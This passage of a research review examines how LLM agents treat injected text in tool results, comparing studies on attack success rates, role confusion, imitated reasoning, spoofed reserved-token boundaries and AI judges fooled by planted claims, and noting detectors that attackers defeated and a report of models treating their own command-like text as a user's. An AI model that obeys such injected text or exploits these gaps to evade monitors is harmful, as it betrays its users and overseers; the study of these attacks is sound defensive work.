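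With function calling and a terminal tool, the page comes back as a tool result, which the harness doesn't search for stop signals. The terminal tool takes two arguments, an opening time and a closing time. The model calls it with 10:00 and 16:00, the harness confirms that both are times of day, and the run ends. Even if the model quotes the quiz in its reasoning, the quiz can affect the answer only by changing the arguments the model passes to the tool.

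### Combining the stop step with function calling

A terminal tool fits into the five-step exchange, since the harness only has to recognise one more tool name. But a model that calls several tools in one turn could fetch the shop's page and submit the hours before it had read the page. A well-designed harness would reject a final answer that arrives alongside other calls.

The interface also requires a result for every tool call, including the last. The Strands tool returns the model's closing message as the result of the stop request. If the conversation continues, the history will contain the agent's own conclusion labeled as a tool result.

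A structured call shows that the model decided to finish, but a third party may have written the answer. In smolagents, one kind of agent writes its tool calls as Python code, so it can pass `final_answer` a variable that contains a whole web page without generating the text itself. The other kind writes its calls in JSON and can do the same. Hugging Face notes that if an argument refers to a stored value, the framework replaces the argument with that value.

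Most answers about the outside world still depend on outside text. The type check will accept a closing time even if it is outdated. If the model mistakes the shop's sentence about the notice on the door for its own work, it will also call the terminal tool too early, and the harness will correctly record that the agent chose to finish.

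## Whether models obey outside text less when it arrives as a tool result

If training on message roles works, a model should follow an instruction less often when it appears in a tool result than when the same words appear in a user message. Two studies from 2026 made this comparison and reached opposite conclusions. They differed in what the injected text tried to achieve and in whether the attacker could adapt to the role label.

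### An early comparison of two interfaces

In *INJECAGENT*, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) compared agents that used function calling with agents that worked from a text prompt. They combined 17 user requests with 62 injected instructions to make 1,054 cases. Each case starts after the agent has called a tool, for instance to look up reviews of a doctor, and the result already contains the injected instruction. Thirty of the instructions tell the agent to do something directly harmful, such as pay money to a stranger. The other 32 tell it to collect private data and email it out, and these count as successful only if the agent does both.

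GPT-4 followed the injected instruction in 24% of cases with a ReAct text prompt and 6.6% with OpenAI's function calling. The paper calls the function-calling agents "fine-tuned", but both GPT-4 agents ran on the same June 2023 model version, so they had the same training and differed only in interface. GPT-3.5's drop from 23.7% to 3.8% is weaker evidence because it compares the June version with one from November.

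The two interfaces differed in several ways. In the text version, the tool's output sat inside the user message, after the word "Observation", together with the user's request and the tool descriptions. The agent also had to write its calls in a prescribed text format. Any of these differences could have given the injected text more influence. The wording of the prompt probably explains little of the gap, because GPT-4's rate for instructions that do direct harm was 14.7% with a long prompt and 11.0% with a short one, compared with 2.9% with function calling.

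The GPT models tended to repeat the injected instruction to the user as if it were the ordinary content of a note or an email, so the low rate doesn't mean that GPT-4 recognised the remaining cases as attacks. Whenever function-calling GPT-4 collected the private data, it also sent the data.

### The same words in a message and in a tool

In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) varied only where the injected instruction appeared, keeping its wording and the interface fixed. They ran ten open-weight models through 98 cases, three times each. An attack counted as successful if the model called a legitimate tool with the arguments the injected text specified, which a program can check.

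Their main score for a model M is

score(M) = ASR_tool(M) − ASR_user(M),

where ASR_tool is the attack success rate when the text arrives through a tool, and ASR_user is the rate when it is in the user message and the model has the same tools available. A negative score means that the model follows the text less often when it comes from a tool. GLM 4.6 scores 37.1 − 35.4 = +1.7 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Qwen2.5 72B scores 39.3 − 74.6 = −35.3.

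Requiring the same tools in both cases makes a large difference. Qwen3 Next 80B followed the text in 16.0% of user messages when it had no tools and in 83.7% when it had them. Without that requirement, its score would have been +25.5 instead of −42.2, and it would have appeared to follow text more often in tool results than in user messages.

Syed and Yasaei sorted the models by whether the developer presents tool use as a main goal of training. The five agent-trained models followed text in tool results less often than text in user messages by an average of 11.6 percentage points, compared with 35.8 points for the five general models. Syed and Yasaei conclude that agent-trained models discount text from tools much less. However, both groups followed text from tools at nearly the same rate, about 41%. The gap is smaller for the agent-trained models because they followed text in user messages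 less often, 52.5% of the time compared with 77.7% for the general models.

### Tool descriptions and tool outputs

Only 24 of the 98 cases put the text in a tool's output. Fifty put it in a tool's description, which the model reads before choosing a tool, and the remaining 24 use one tool's description to give instructions about a different tool. The overall score therefore mostly measures how much models trust tool descriptions. Models have some reason to obey descriptions but not web pages, because the developer usually supplies the descriptions and OpenAI's software places them in the system message.

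Agent-trained models followed the injected text in 53.3% of the description cases and 6.7% of the output cases. The last two columns of this table show only the output cases and are calculated from the published counts.

| Model | All cases, through a tool | All cases, in the user message | Score | Output cases, in the tool's output | Output cases, in the user message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent-trained* | | | | | |
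| GPT-OSS 20B | 43.9% | 45.6% | −1.7 | 8% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 47.3% | 36.7% | +10.5 | 6% | 17% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 34.7% | 61.2% | −26.5 | 0% | 19% |
| GLM 4.6 | 37.1% | 35.4% | +1.7 | 0% | 7% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 41.5% | 83.7% | −42.2 | 19% | 69% |
| *General* | | | | | |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.2% | 73.1% | −48.0 | 24% | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.1% | 79.3% | −39.1 | 33% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 39.3% | 74.6% | −35.3 | 14% | 42% |
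| DeepSeek V3 | 45.6% | 75.9% | −30.3 | 1% | 28% |
| Qwen3 235B | 59.2% | 85.7% | −26.5 | 11% | 54% |

All ten models followed the text less often when it came in a tool's output than in a user message, although the gap for Llama 3.3 70B is small enough to be chance. On average, the rate fell from 26.1% to 6.7% in agent-trained models and from 43.3% to 16.7% in general ones. In one example, the user pastes in an email and asks for a summary, while in the tool version the agent fetches the same email itself. These results are good evidence that the tool label helps, at least against text that asks for an unwanted action. As in Rashidi's tests, though, some of the low rates may come from models that never opened the email.

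Syed and Yasaei describe the contrast between 53.3% and 6.7% as the same text in two places, but the figures come from different cases, and the description cases were stronger attacks to begin with. When the text was in the user message, agent-trained models followed the description cases 60.4% of the time and the output cases 26.1%. Moving the text into a description removed about an eighth of its effect, while moving it into an output removed about three quarters. The difference was much smaller in general models, where a description removed about half of the effect and an output about three fifths.

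A tool description's influence comes partly from the tool being available to call. When the same description appeared as catalogue text for a tool the models couldn't use, the rate at which agent-trained models followed it fell from 53.3% to 25.5%. Syed and Yasaei also moved the text into the system message, where agent-trained models followed it 49.7% of the time and general models 56.5%. Those rates are higher than for text from tools but lower than for the user message, so the models did not follow the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system message above the user.

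The researchers also examined the internal activations of Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B, using only the description cases. A simple classifier could tell hostile from harmless user messages with at least 94% accuracy, but it did little better than chance when the same hostile text was in a tool description. A monitor trained on hostile user messages could therefore miss the same words in a tool description.

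The format of a tool's output may also matter. In *ToolHazard* (2026), a study of attacks on agents in simulated environments, injected text succeeded much more often in free-form output than in structured formats such as JSON. The researchers suspect that the structured syntax shows the model where the data begins and ends. Zhan, Liang and colleagues had earlier found higher success rates in fields that hold free text, such as the body of a tweet, than in narrow ones, such as the name of a calendar event.

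### Answers to be graded

In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, Gros and Gleave (2026) expected the tool label to protect AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. A judge shouldn't trust the answer it grades, because whoever supplied it may want a good grade. Developers usually paste the answer into the user message, but Gros and Gleave put it in the result of a mock tool call, which they wrote into the conversation themselves and the judge never chose to make.

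The researchers tested seven models on three tasks: marking a maths answer right or wrong against a reference, rating an answer from 1 to 10, and choosing the better of two answers. An automated search, run with equal effort for each layout, looked for text that would earn a good grade without a good answer. They then tried the best text from each search on 60 new questions.

Of the 60 comparisons between layouts, the tool result was clearly easier to attack in 29, clearly harder in one, and the other 30 were inconclusive. Attacks did the most damage in maths grading. In all the layouts below, the grading instructions are in the system message, and the warning tells the judge not to trust the answer.

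| Model | Answer in the user message | Answer in a tool result | User message, with warning | Tool result, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 60% | 2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75% | 97% | 65% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 91% | 36% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 91% | 52% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26% | 53% | 34% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 52% | 80% | 36% | 68% |
| Qwen3 8B | 91% | 100% | 81% | 99% |

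Without a warning, every model did worse when the answer arrived as a tool result, though GPT-5.4's gap could be chance. The models graded ordinary answers almost perfectly in every layout, so the tool result hadn't made them worse at grading in general. The effect of a warning varied widely. It made GPT-5.4 nearly immune when the answer was in the user message but had no effect when the answer was in a tool result. Gemma 4 was safest with a tool result and a warning, the only comparison where the tool result clearly helped.

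The results on the other tasks were less consistent. The standard program for the rating task takes the first rating in the judge's reply, so a judge that quoted a rating from the untrusted answer counted as fooled even if it then gave a low rating itself. Gros and Gleave repeated the search with a program that takes the last rating. Most success rates fell sharply, but in 11 of 18 comparisons they were still clearly higher when the answer was in a tool result. Sonnet 4.6's rate was 2% with the answer in the user message and 21% with it in a tool result. When judges chose between two answers, most rates were around 10% or lower, and the tool result made a large difference only for Qwen3 8B.

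Attacks succeeded much less often when the model reasoned before giving its verdict, though Gros and Gleave checked this for only one model, GPT-5.4 mini. With a medium amount of reasoning, the success rate of the same attacks on maths grading fell from 97% to 27% in the tool result and from 75% to 25% in the user message, so the choice of layout hardly mattered any more. With both reasoning and a warning, the rates were 8% for the tool result and 11% for the user message. However, the search had found these attacks against the model without reasoning, and a new search against the model with reasoning might find better ones.

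An older result seems to contradict these, but it doesn't show that the tool label contributed anything. When testing SecAlign, Chen and colleagues put untrusted text in the output of a dummy tool and the real instruction in the user message. GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had reportedly trained on the instruction hierarchy, followed the injected text only 1% of the time. However, Chen and colleagues used one simple fixed attack and didn't report how often GPT-4o mini followed the same text in the user message, so the 1% may reflect a weak attack or a resistant model.

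### Commands and claims

Gros and Gleave offer an explanation that they call speculative. In training, tool results are usually a source of truth, since a web search or a program's output is often more accurate than the user or the model's own memory. A model may therefore learn to treat the tool label as a sign that text is reliable, even while it learns not to follow instructions in that text.

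This would reconcile the two studies. Syed and Yasaei's texts instruct the agent to act, for example by sending an email to a new address. A false statement about the answer can be enough to mislead a judge, even without an instruction, and many of the texts that succeeded against the judges made such statements. GPT-5.4's response to the warning also fits if its trust in tool results outweighed the system message. Results from McCauley and colleagues' benchmark suggest the same, since several models were more easily led to change the facts in a reply than to make a forbidden tool call.

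The evidence is still thin. Other texts in the judge study claimed authority or told the judge what to write, and Gros and Gleave don't report how often each kind succeeded. If the commands also worked better when they arrived as a tool result, the explanation would be wrong. The effect of reasoning isn't evidence either way, because a judge that reasons can compare the answer with the reference.

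Differences in the studies' designs could also explain the conflict without reference to reliability. Syed and Yasaei moved a fixed text from one place to another, which measures how much less effective that text becomes. Gros and Gleave let the attacker search for a new text in each layout, which measures whether the attacker becomes less successful. A tool-result label could weaken every text written for a user message, yet an attacker might still find other texts that work just as well. The mock tool call could also matter, because a model may respond unusually to the result of a call it did not make. So could the position of the text. In the simplified layout that Gros and Gleave print, the tool result comes last in the judge's input, while their user message for maths grading ends with a request to evaluate the answer.

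Ye and colleagues argue that models recognise a source mainly by its style. If so, the label should make little difference, which would fit the 30 inconclusive comparisons better than the 29 in which the tool result did harm.

If Gros and Gleave are right, the tool label makes the bookshop agent less likely to obey the command to join the mailing list but more likely to accept the shop's claim about having checked the notice on the door.

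### What fixed attacks leave out

InjecAgent and the matched-channel study both used attacks that the researchers wrote in advance and didn't revise. A low attack success rate on such a test shows only that a model resists those particular texts. The rate usually rises, often severalfold, once attackers adapt, as CAISI's red team showed. Zhan, Song and colleagues cite a stronger attack that raised the success rate on AgentDojo from 5.18% to 32.05%.

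Making a fixed attack more forceful can raise or lower its success rate, so the results can mislead in either direction. InjecAgent tests a second version of every case, adding the same line of emphasis to each injected instruction. The added line doubled the attack success rate for text-prompted GPT-4 to 47%, hardly changed it for function-calling GPT-4 (7.1%), and lowered it for Claude 2 from 11.4% to 3.4%. Claude 2 flagged far more of the strengthened instructions as suspicious. In Rashidi's tests of GPT-4o mini, success ranged from 25% to 75% depending on the tone of the injected text, but the tests used only 20 scenarios and none of the new versions differed significantly from the original.

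Averages also understate what a determined attacker could do, because a real attacker would keep the best text found across searches. In the judge study, some searches found a text that almost always worked and others found nothing useful. With the answer in a tool result and no warning, GPT-5.4's average was 60%, but about a quarter of the searches produced a text that succeeded at least 97% of the time.

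Attack success also depends on the test setting. When Syed and Yasaei ran their ten models on 379 cases from MCPTox, a benchmark built from real tools with realistic names, success rates ranged from 1.8% to 20.8%, compared with 16% to 73% in their own description cases. The models ranked in a broadly similar order on both sets, with a correlation of 0.62, but the sample is so small that the true figure could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.87. Syed and Yasaei therefore defend the differences between channels but not the absolute rates. They also tested no closed models. The most capable models in the judge study were GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones.

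### An experiment that could settle the question

Nobody in these studies put both commands and false claims in both places and measured them separately. The bookshop page would make a simple test. In some runs it would carry an instruction, such as a request to fill in the mailing-list form, and in others a false claim, such as the assurance that someone had checked the hours. The user would paste the page into half of the conversations, and the agent would open it with a tool in the other half. With A as the attack success rate, the effects of the tool result are

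D_command = A(command, tool result) − A(command, user message)

D_claim = A(claim, tool result) − A(claim, user message).

Gros and Gleave's explanation predicts that D_command is negative and D_claim is positive. If both are negative, tool results influence the models less, as providers intend. If both are close to zero, the label has little effect on them.

To rule out the other explanations, the agent would have to make its own tool calls, and the same closing line would have to follow the page in both places. Researchers would search for attack texts separately in each place, with equal effort, then swap the texts to see whether the label makes a given text less effective or the attacker only needs a different one. They would run every test with and without reasoning, and record whether the model ever received the page. Reliably detecting a drop from 30% to 20% takes about 300 independent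 cases per condition, far more than the 24 output cases in the matched-channel study.

The test would also need pages with true claims, because a model that rejected every claim in a tool result would have an excellent D_claim but couldn't use accurate information, such as a shop's closing time, to answer a question.

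## Whether models tell sources apart by label, wording or position

An agent that obeys a line in a tool result may have mistaken it for the user's words, or it may have recognised the source and obeyed anyway. An attack success rate doesn't distinguish between the two cases. In 2026, four research groups investigated which cues models use to tell sources apart, and each reached a different answer: the wording of the text, a mixture of wording and format, the reserved token that opens a message, and the order of the messages.

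### Role probes

Ye and colleagues built role probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations and estimate which role the model assigns to each token. In ordinary transcripts, label and style go together. User messages carry the user label and also sound like users, so a classifier trained on them could learn either cue. The researchers therefore took neutral passages from web crawls and wrapped each one in five labels in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. The words were identical in all five copies, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. If h_t is the model's internal vector for token t, then

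reasoning score(t) = P(reasoning | h_t),

and the same classifier gives a user score, a tool score and so on.

They then applied the probe to a short conversation with gpt-oss-20b about gardening and measured the model's reasoning passages.

| Labels on the conversation | Average reasoning score of those passages |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | 85% |
| No labels | 83% |
| Everything labelled as user text | 85% |

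Under the correct labels, the user's own words scored 3% and the model's answers 5%, so the probe worked on real dialogue. But removing or falsifying the labels made almost no difference. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has a single internal feature for "this is my reasoning", which both the label and the style activate, though style does so more strongly.

These three numbers come from one conversation with one model. A larger test used 200 real conversations and four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. When the researchers put user-style text under a tool label, its user score stayed between 76% and 88%, and its tool score never exceeded 20%.

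The scores also predicted whether an attack would succeed. In 1,000 trials, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a command to send out a private file. The command was always the same, but the text around it came from 212 templates, which changed how much the command looked like user text to the model. The attack succeeded in 2% of trials in the group with the lowest user scores and 70% in the group with the highest.

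In a separate set of 626 attempts with text that imitated the model's reasoning, success rose from 9% to 90% as the reasoning score increased. When another model rephrased the imitations in a plainer style but kept the argument, their average reasoning score fell from 79% to 29%. Before the rephrasing, the imitations scored higher than the model's genuine reasoning, which averaged 68%. Across six OpenAI models, the same kind of rephrasing cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones (60% and 63%), which makes sense if a model doesn't re-examine conclusions it takes for its own.

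*A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, a companion essay by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), cautions that the probes need a model that separates its roles cleanly, which gpt-oss-20b does unusually well. In other models, reasoning is often harder to separate. The leading closed models now mostly resist imitated reasoning, apparently because they have learned to discount reasoning that doesn't sound like their own. The essay also reports that, even without an attacker, Claude models have sometimes written text that sounds like a user's command and later treated it as a real one, which could let an agent approve its own actions.

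### What a probe score can show

The neutral passages contained little text that sounded like a user or like a model reasoning, so training never penalised the probe for reacting to style. A high score shows that style pushes the activations in the same direction as the label does, but the model could still represent the true label along another direction that the probe does not measure. Ye and colleagues concede something close to this in a footnote, where they call the two features the same "up to overlapping linear projections".

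Conversely, a probe can be accurate without showing that a model represents who wrote what. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, trained classifiers to recognise the source of text in four open-weight models and got 97.5% to 100% accuracy. But accuracy was already nearly perfect at the earliest layer and fell to chance without the delimiters, because the classifiers had mostly learned to detect formatting.

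Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested an adapted role probe on Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, with 2,000 injections per model and 1,000 harmless controls. They scored how much the outside text looked like system text, not user text. They then used AUROC, the chance that a random injection scores higher than a random control, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| | Injections the model followed | Injections it didn't follow |
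|---|---|---|
| Role probe, Qwen3.6 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Role probe, Gemma 4 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Attention measure, Qwen3.6 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Attention measure, Gemma 4 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

On Qwen3.6, the role probe detected successful injections much better than failed ones, as Ye and colleagues' theory predicts. On Gemma 4, the difference was small. A measure of how far the model's attention had shifted from the user's task did better on both models. Role confusion therefore seems to help injections succeed, but it isn't the best available predictor of success.

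### The same words under different labels

Two studies that kept the words fixed and changed only the label found that the label does affect models, although the gardening result might suggest it has almost no effect.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed the same text in an assistant, user or system message in 25 open-weight models. In 13 of them, the internal representation of the assistant version was distinct from the other two. Seven of the 13 could also identify the message as their own, and no model without the distinct representation could. In six of those seven, the researchers overwrote the few internal coordinates that encoded the distinction, and the models almost stopped identifying their own messages as theirs. When the researchers wrote the assistant pattern into a user's message, the models identified that message as their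 own more often.

Both gpt-oss models are among the seven. This is compatible with the gardening conversation, because Li and colleagues never tested cases where label and style conflict. They used the same words in every role, so the label was the only cue.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong intermediate claim in a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other runs, they also repeated the claim verbatim as a user message, a tool result or a stored memory. The best of these labels raised the rate of explicit corrections by 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of 12 settings, and the increase in the other two was not significant. Some of this increase may come from seeing the claim twice, but comparing the labels with each other avoids that problem because the claim is repeated under each one. On arithmetic, Llama 3.3 70B never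 corrected the claim when it appeared only in the model's reasoning, but did so in 60% of cases when it was repeated as a user message, 87% as a memory and 3% as a tool result. Each setting had only 30 problems, and models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error.

This makes mistaken authorship worse for the bookshop agent. If the agent mistakes the shop's sentence about the notice on the door for its own earlier thought, it has skipped the second source and is also less likely to question the claim.

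### A mixture of wording and format

Edelman and colleagues think models use two kinds of cue. Content cues are the style and meaning of a message. Structural cues are anything that looks like a message boundary, including imitations in ordinary text.

A task called Who Said What tests how models tell sources apart. A model reads a conversation and says whether a given snippet came from a tool result. In one version, the snippet's wording suggested the wrong source. In the other, the messages held random web text and only the imitation boundaries were misleading. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever fooled by wording but failed on false boundaries, while GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by wording. The results change with the phrasing of the question, so they are weak evidence of how any particular model behaves.

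Edelman and colleagues tested how much authority outside text can gain by imitating the wording and format of a user message, comparing it with genuine requests. They had the real user ask for each of the attacker's tasks in AgentDojo's office setting, then placed the same task in a tool result.

| Model | Did the task for the real user | Did it for text in a tool result | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
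| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |

The comparison changes how an attack success rate reads. Opus 5's 29.7% looks like fair resistance to outside text, but the model did these tasks no more often when the user asked for them. Its restraint came from the tasks and not from their source. (The ratio above 100% is within the margin of error.)

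The attacker in this test could put any characters into the tool result, which is more freedom than AgentDojo normally allows. With the benchmark's usual output format, the ratio for GPT-5.4 was still 86.6%, but the attack failed on Opus 5. With JSON output and escaped characters, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5.

Training models not to rely on one kind of cue did little to reduce their reliance on the other. Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3.5-27B on the Who Said What task and tested them on imitations they had kept out of training. The table gives the share of correct answers.

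| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading wording | Trained against false boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No imitation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading wording | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| False boundaries in Qwen's own format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| False boundaries in other formats | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

A two-layer toy model shows how this might happen. After ordinary instruction training, it identified the source from nearby words. After training to resist misleading words, it attended instead to the most recent role name at the start of a message, and it treated false boundaries the same as real ones. Companies that train mainly against persuasive wording could produce models with the same weakness, though outsiders don't know what mix of attacks they use.

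### A detector built on the mismatch

The harness always has access to a message's true role. Edelman and colleagues use this to detect impersonation. If the model internally treats part of a tool result as something other than tool output, software can raise an alarm before the agent acts.

The first version of the detector asked the model who had sent each passage. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B misattributed a passage exactly when the attack in it had succeeded. This is good evidence, at least for this kind of attack, for Ye and colleagues' claim that models obey outside text because they mistake its source. The detector was slow and easy to defeat. When the outside text also included instructions for answering such questions, detection fell from 100% to 0% for Gemma and 25% for Qwen.

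The second version is a role probe. Edelman and colleagues trained it on whole conversations filled with random tokens, so that it couldn't rely on style or meaning, whereas Ye and colleagues had trained theirs on single messages. The probe scores every token in a tool result, and the alarm depends on the highest score. On both models, it caught more than 99% of the impersonations, including those that had evaded the first version, with no false alarms. It outperformed classifiers trained on actual injections and the best of more than 100 probes built using Ye and colleagues' method.

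The detector raised no false alarms in 2,156 clean runs and conversations. If those cases are independent, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 700, which would matter to a company whose agents read millions of pages. The 99% is a share of only the attacks that fooled the model at least once in eight runs, which is a reasonable way to test a detector of confusion but doesn't give the detection rate for all attempts. The method needs access to the model's activations, so customers of a closed model can't add it themselves. It also can't detect an injection that doesn't impersonate anyone, such as the Larkfield page's open invitation to join a mailing list.

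### What a single reserved token is worth

Reserved tokens offer protection only if software never produces one from outside text. Zhan and colleagues found that vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, converts the printed form of a marker in a tool result into the real reserved token. The operator can change this behavior. A log of the conversation looks the same whether the characters reached the model as one reserved token or as several ordinary ones.

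They used this to measure how much of an attack's power comes from the token itself. Splitting a marker also makes the input longer, so they needed a control. In the matched version, the markers keep their reserved tokens, and ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result are in more pieces than usual, which brings the total to the same length. The identity gap is then

Δ = ASR(matched) − ASR(split),

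where ASR is the attack success rate. Both inputs have the same characters and the same number of tokens. On InjecAgent's direct-harm cases, GLM-4.5 followed the injected instruction 71.1% of the time in the matched version and 11.1% in the split one, so Δ = 60.0 points.

| Model | Reserved tokens, matched length | Ordinary tokens | No imitation markers | Gap, direct harm | Gap, data theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
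| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 51.6% | 58.2 | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 60.0 | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 58.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 20.4% | 8.1 | 0.5 |

The first three columns of rates are for direct harm. On three model families, most of the attack's success came from the reserved token, with gaps of 39 to 66 points. On Llama and Seed-OSS, the attack succeeded less often with markers in ordinary tokens than with no markers at all. On Qwen3 8B, however, the appearance of the markers alone raised the success rate from 20% to 75%.

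Qwen's small gap depended on its reasoning. With reasoning switched off, the gap for direct harm grew from 8 to 50 points because success with ordinary tokens fell to 36%. The model had apparently been using reasoning to infer from the text that a new message had begun, which it didn't need to do with a real reserved token.

Zhan and colleagues also kept every token in place and replaced only the input vector at each marker. Success on Llama was 58% with the average of the ordinary pieces' vectors and 96% with the vector of an unrelated reserved token, close to the original 98%. So the effect doesn't seem to depend on the exact marker. In three pairs of models, the instruction-tuned version had a stronger preference for reserved markers than its base model, which suggests that chat training teaches the association. The gap also appeared in complete agent tasks on AgentDojo, at 10.3 points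 for Qwen3 8B and 6.8 for Qwen3 32B.

Hugging Face's tokenizer software has a setting that breaks up reserved tokens in outside text, but it only affects tokens that a model's configuration declares as special. Zhan and colleagues found 67 distinct configurations among the 400 most-downloaded chat models, and 33 of them, covering 255 models, leave out markers for tool calls and tool results. On every tested model that has these markers, imitations built only from them gave gaps of 9.4 to 19.9 points. An operator could therefore turn the setting on and still leave tool results, including web pages, unprotected. A safer method is to encode outside text separately, with a tokenizer that can't produce reserved tokens.

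Even that protection removes only the easiest attack. An automated search that tried other spellings against the protected models came within 1.6 to 12.2 points of the success rate without protection. All of these results apply to models that operators run themselves. Hosted services may reject or convert such markers before they reach the model.

### Order, role and label

The policies and requests that agents receive in practice usually don't imitate anything. WhoWins, the benchmark Laddha and colleagues used to study harmless conflicts, contains only plain sentences. It can change a sentence's position, chat role or text label, such as "operator policy", while keeping the other two fixed. The study tested 14 models, most with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 26 configurations, and scored 1,887,356 replies to 1,080 scenarios.

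In one trial with five sources, the model had to produce a data record for a web service, and each source specified a different style for the field names. The sources appeared in the input in this order, and I use an account number to illustrate each style.

| Chat role | Source named in the text | Style it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| System | Operator's policy | accountId |
| System (same message) | Repository configuration | AccountId |
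| User | None | account-id |
| Tool | Tool that reads the configuration | ACCOUNT_ID |
| User | The task itself | No style |
| User | Note saved in an earlier session | account_id |

Qwen3 8B, with reasoning off, read the configuration again and wrote the names in capitals. It followed the instruction in the tool result, which was neither the first, the last nor the highest-ranked. The study needed many trials because a single one provides very little evidence.

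The order of two conflicting lines had a large effect, and its direction depended on whether they shared a message. When they did, models followed the first line in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the lines were in separate messages, that share was only 23% to 63%, and models followed the later one more often in 16 of the 26 configurations. Among user messages, tool results and saved notes, Qwen 3 followed the later line 69% to 89% of the time, Qwen 3.5 60% to 81%, and gpt-oss 51% to 58%.

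To separate the effect of role from that of label, Laddha and colleagues put the operator's policy either in the system message or in a user message under an identical text label. In tasks where the model had to call a tool or write a file, a policy at the start of the input took precedence less often in the real system message than in the labelled user message, by 6 to 49 points, in all 26 configurations. This drop may reflect position rather than a failure of the instruction hierarchy, because chat templates also put the tool definitions in the system message, so the policy's position relative to them changed too. The drop disappeared in formatting tasks, which had no such tools. On gpt-oss, the real system role clearly helped when the policy came last. The policy then took precedence 88% of the time, compared with 54% to 63% for the same labelled text in a user message.

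Whether a line came from the user or a tool result also had some effect. With the order balanced, gpt-oss-20b followed the user's line over the tool's in 77% of its decided replies, and gpt-oss-120b did so in 69%. For Qwen3 14B without reasoning, the figure was 53%, barely above chance. The lines were harmless style rules, and a sensible agent might well follow such rules from a tool that reads configuration files, so these rates don't carry over to hostile web pages.

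### How far the four findings conflict

All four groups found that models use cues other than the true message boundary, and three of the four explanations involve a cue that an outsider can imitate in plain text. The groups disagree about which cue matters most, but each could measure only the effects of the cues it varied.

| Study | Most important cue | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Wording | Order, in the main probe experiments |
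| Edelman and colleagues | Wording and format, in different mixtures | Outside text never contained a real reserved token |
| Zhan and colleagues | The reserved token | The characters and their position |
| Laddha and colleagues | Order, with role stronger on gpt-oss | The wording of each instruction |

In WhoWins, every source uses the same plain style, so style can't affect the result and order can have more influence. In Zhan and colleagues' main comparison, the characters stay the same, so only the token can affect the result. Ye and colleagues' gardening test sets reasoning in a strongly marked style against a label, so style should appear most powerful there. A separate analysis in their work also shows a sign of the position effect. Text looked less like system text to the model the further it was from the start, and inserting system labels didn't change that.

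Results for the same model conflict less than the headline findings suggest. With neutral wording, gpt-oss-20b recognises its own messages by their label and usually follows the developer's policy. When text is strongly styled, the style influences it more than the label does. Given time to reason, Qwen3 8B treats imitation markers as boundaries with or without the reserved token. When plain instructions conflict, it tends to follow the later message.

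Differences between model families explain some of the rest. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of conflicting instructions, once with one instruction in the system message and the other in the user message, and once with both in the user message. Moving an instruction to the system message raised the share of replies that followed it by 45 percentage points on Gemma 4 31B and 20 on gpt-oss-20b. It made almost no difference on two other Gemma models, one of which has no separate system role, and lowered the share by 15 to 29 points on Qwen2.5 7B and two Llama models.

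Edelman and colleagues' mixture account fits all of these results, but its weakness is that a mixture with unspecified proportions can fit almost any result. The studies still conflict on markers written in ordinary tokens, which had little effect on Llama, GLM-4.5 and Seed-OSS in Zhan and colleagues' tests, although Edelman and colleagues fooled newer closed models using only such markers. Edelman and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the attack is made. It could equally be that stronger models reason more about what they read, as Qwen3 8B did.

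WhoWins also raises a doubt about role confusion as a general explanation. Its instructions mostly name their source explicitly, and none impersonates another source. A model that follows the later instruction may identify its source correctly but rank the sources badly, and better role recognition wouldn't fix that.

A decisive experiment would vary all the cues in the same models, with harmless instructions. If p is the probability that the model follows a given line, the results could go into

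log[p / (1 − p)] = b_0 + b_1·wording + b_2·role + b_3·token + b_4·position,

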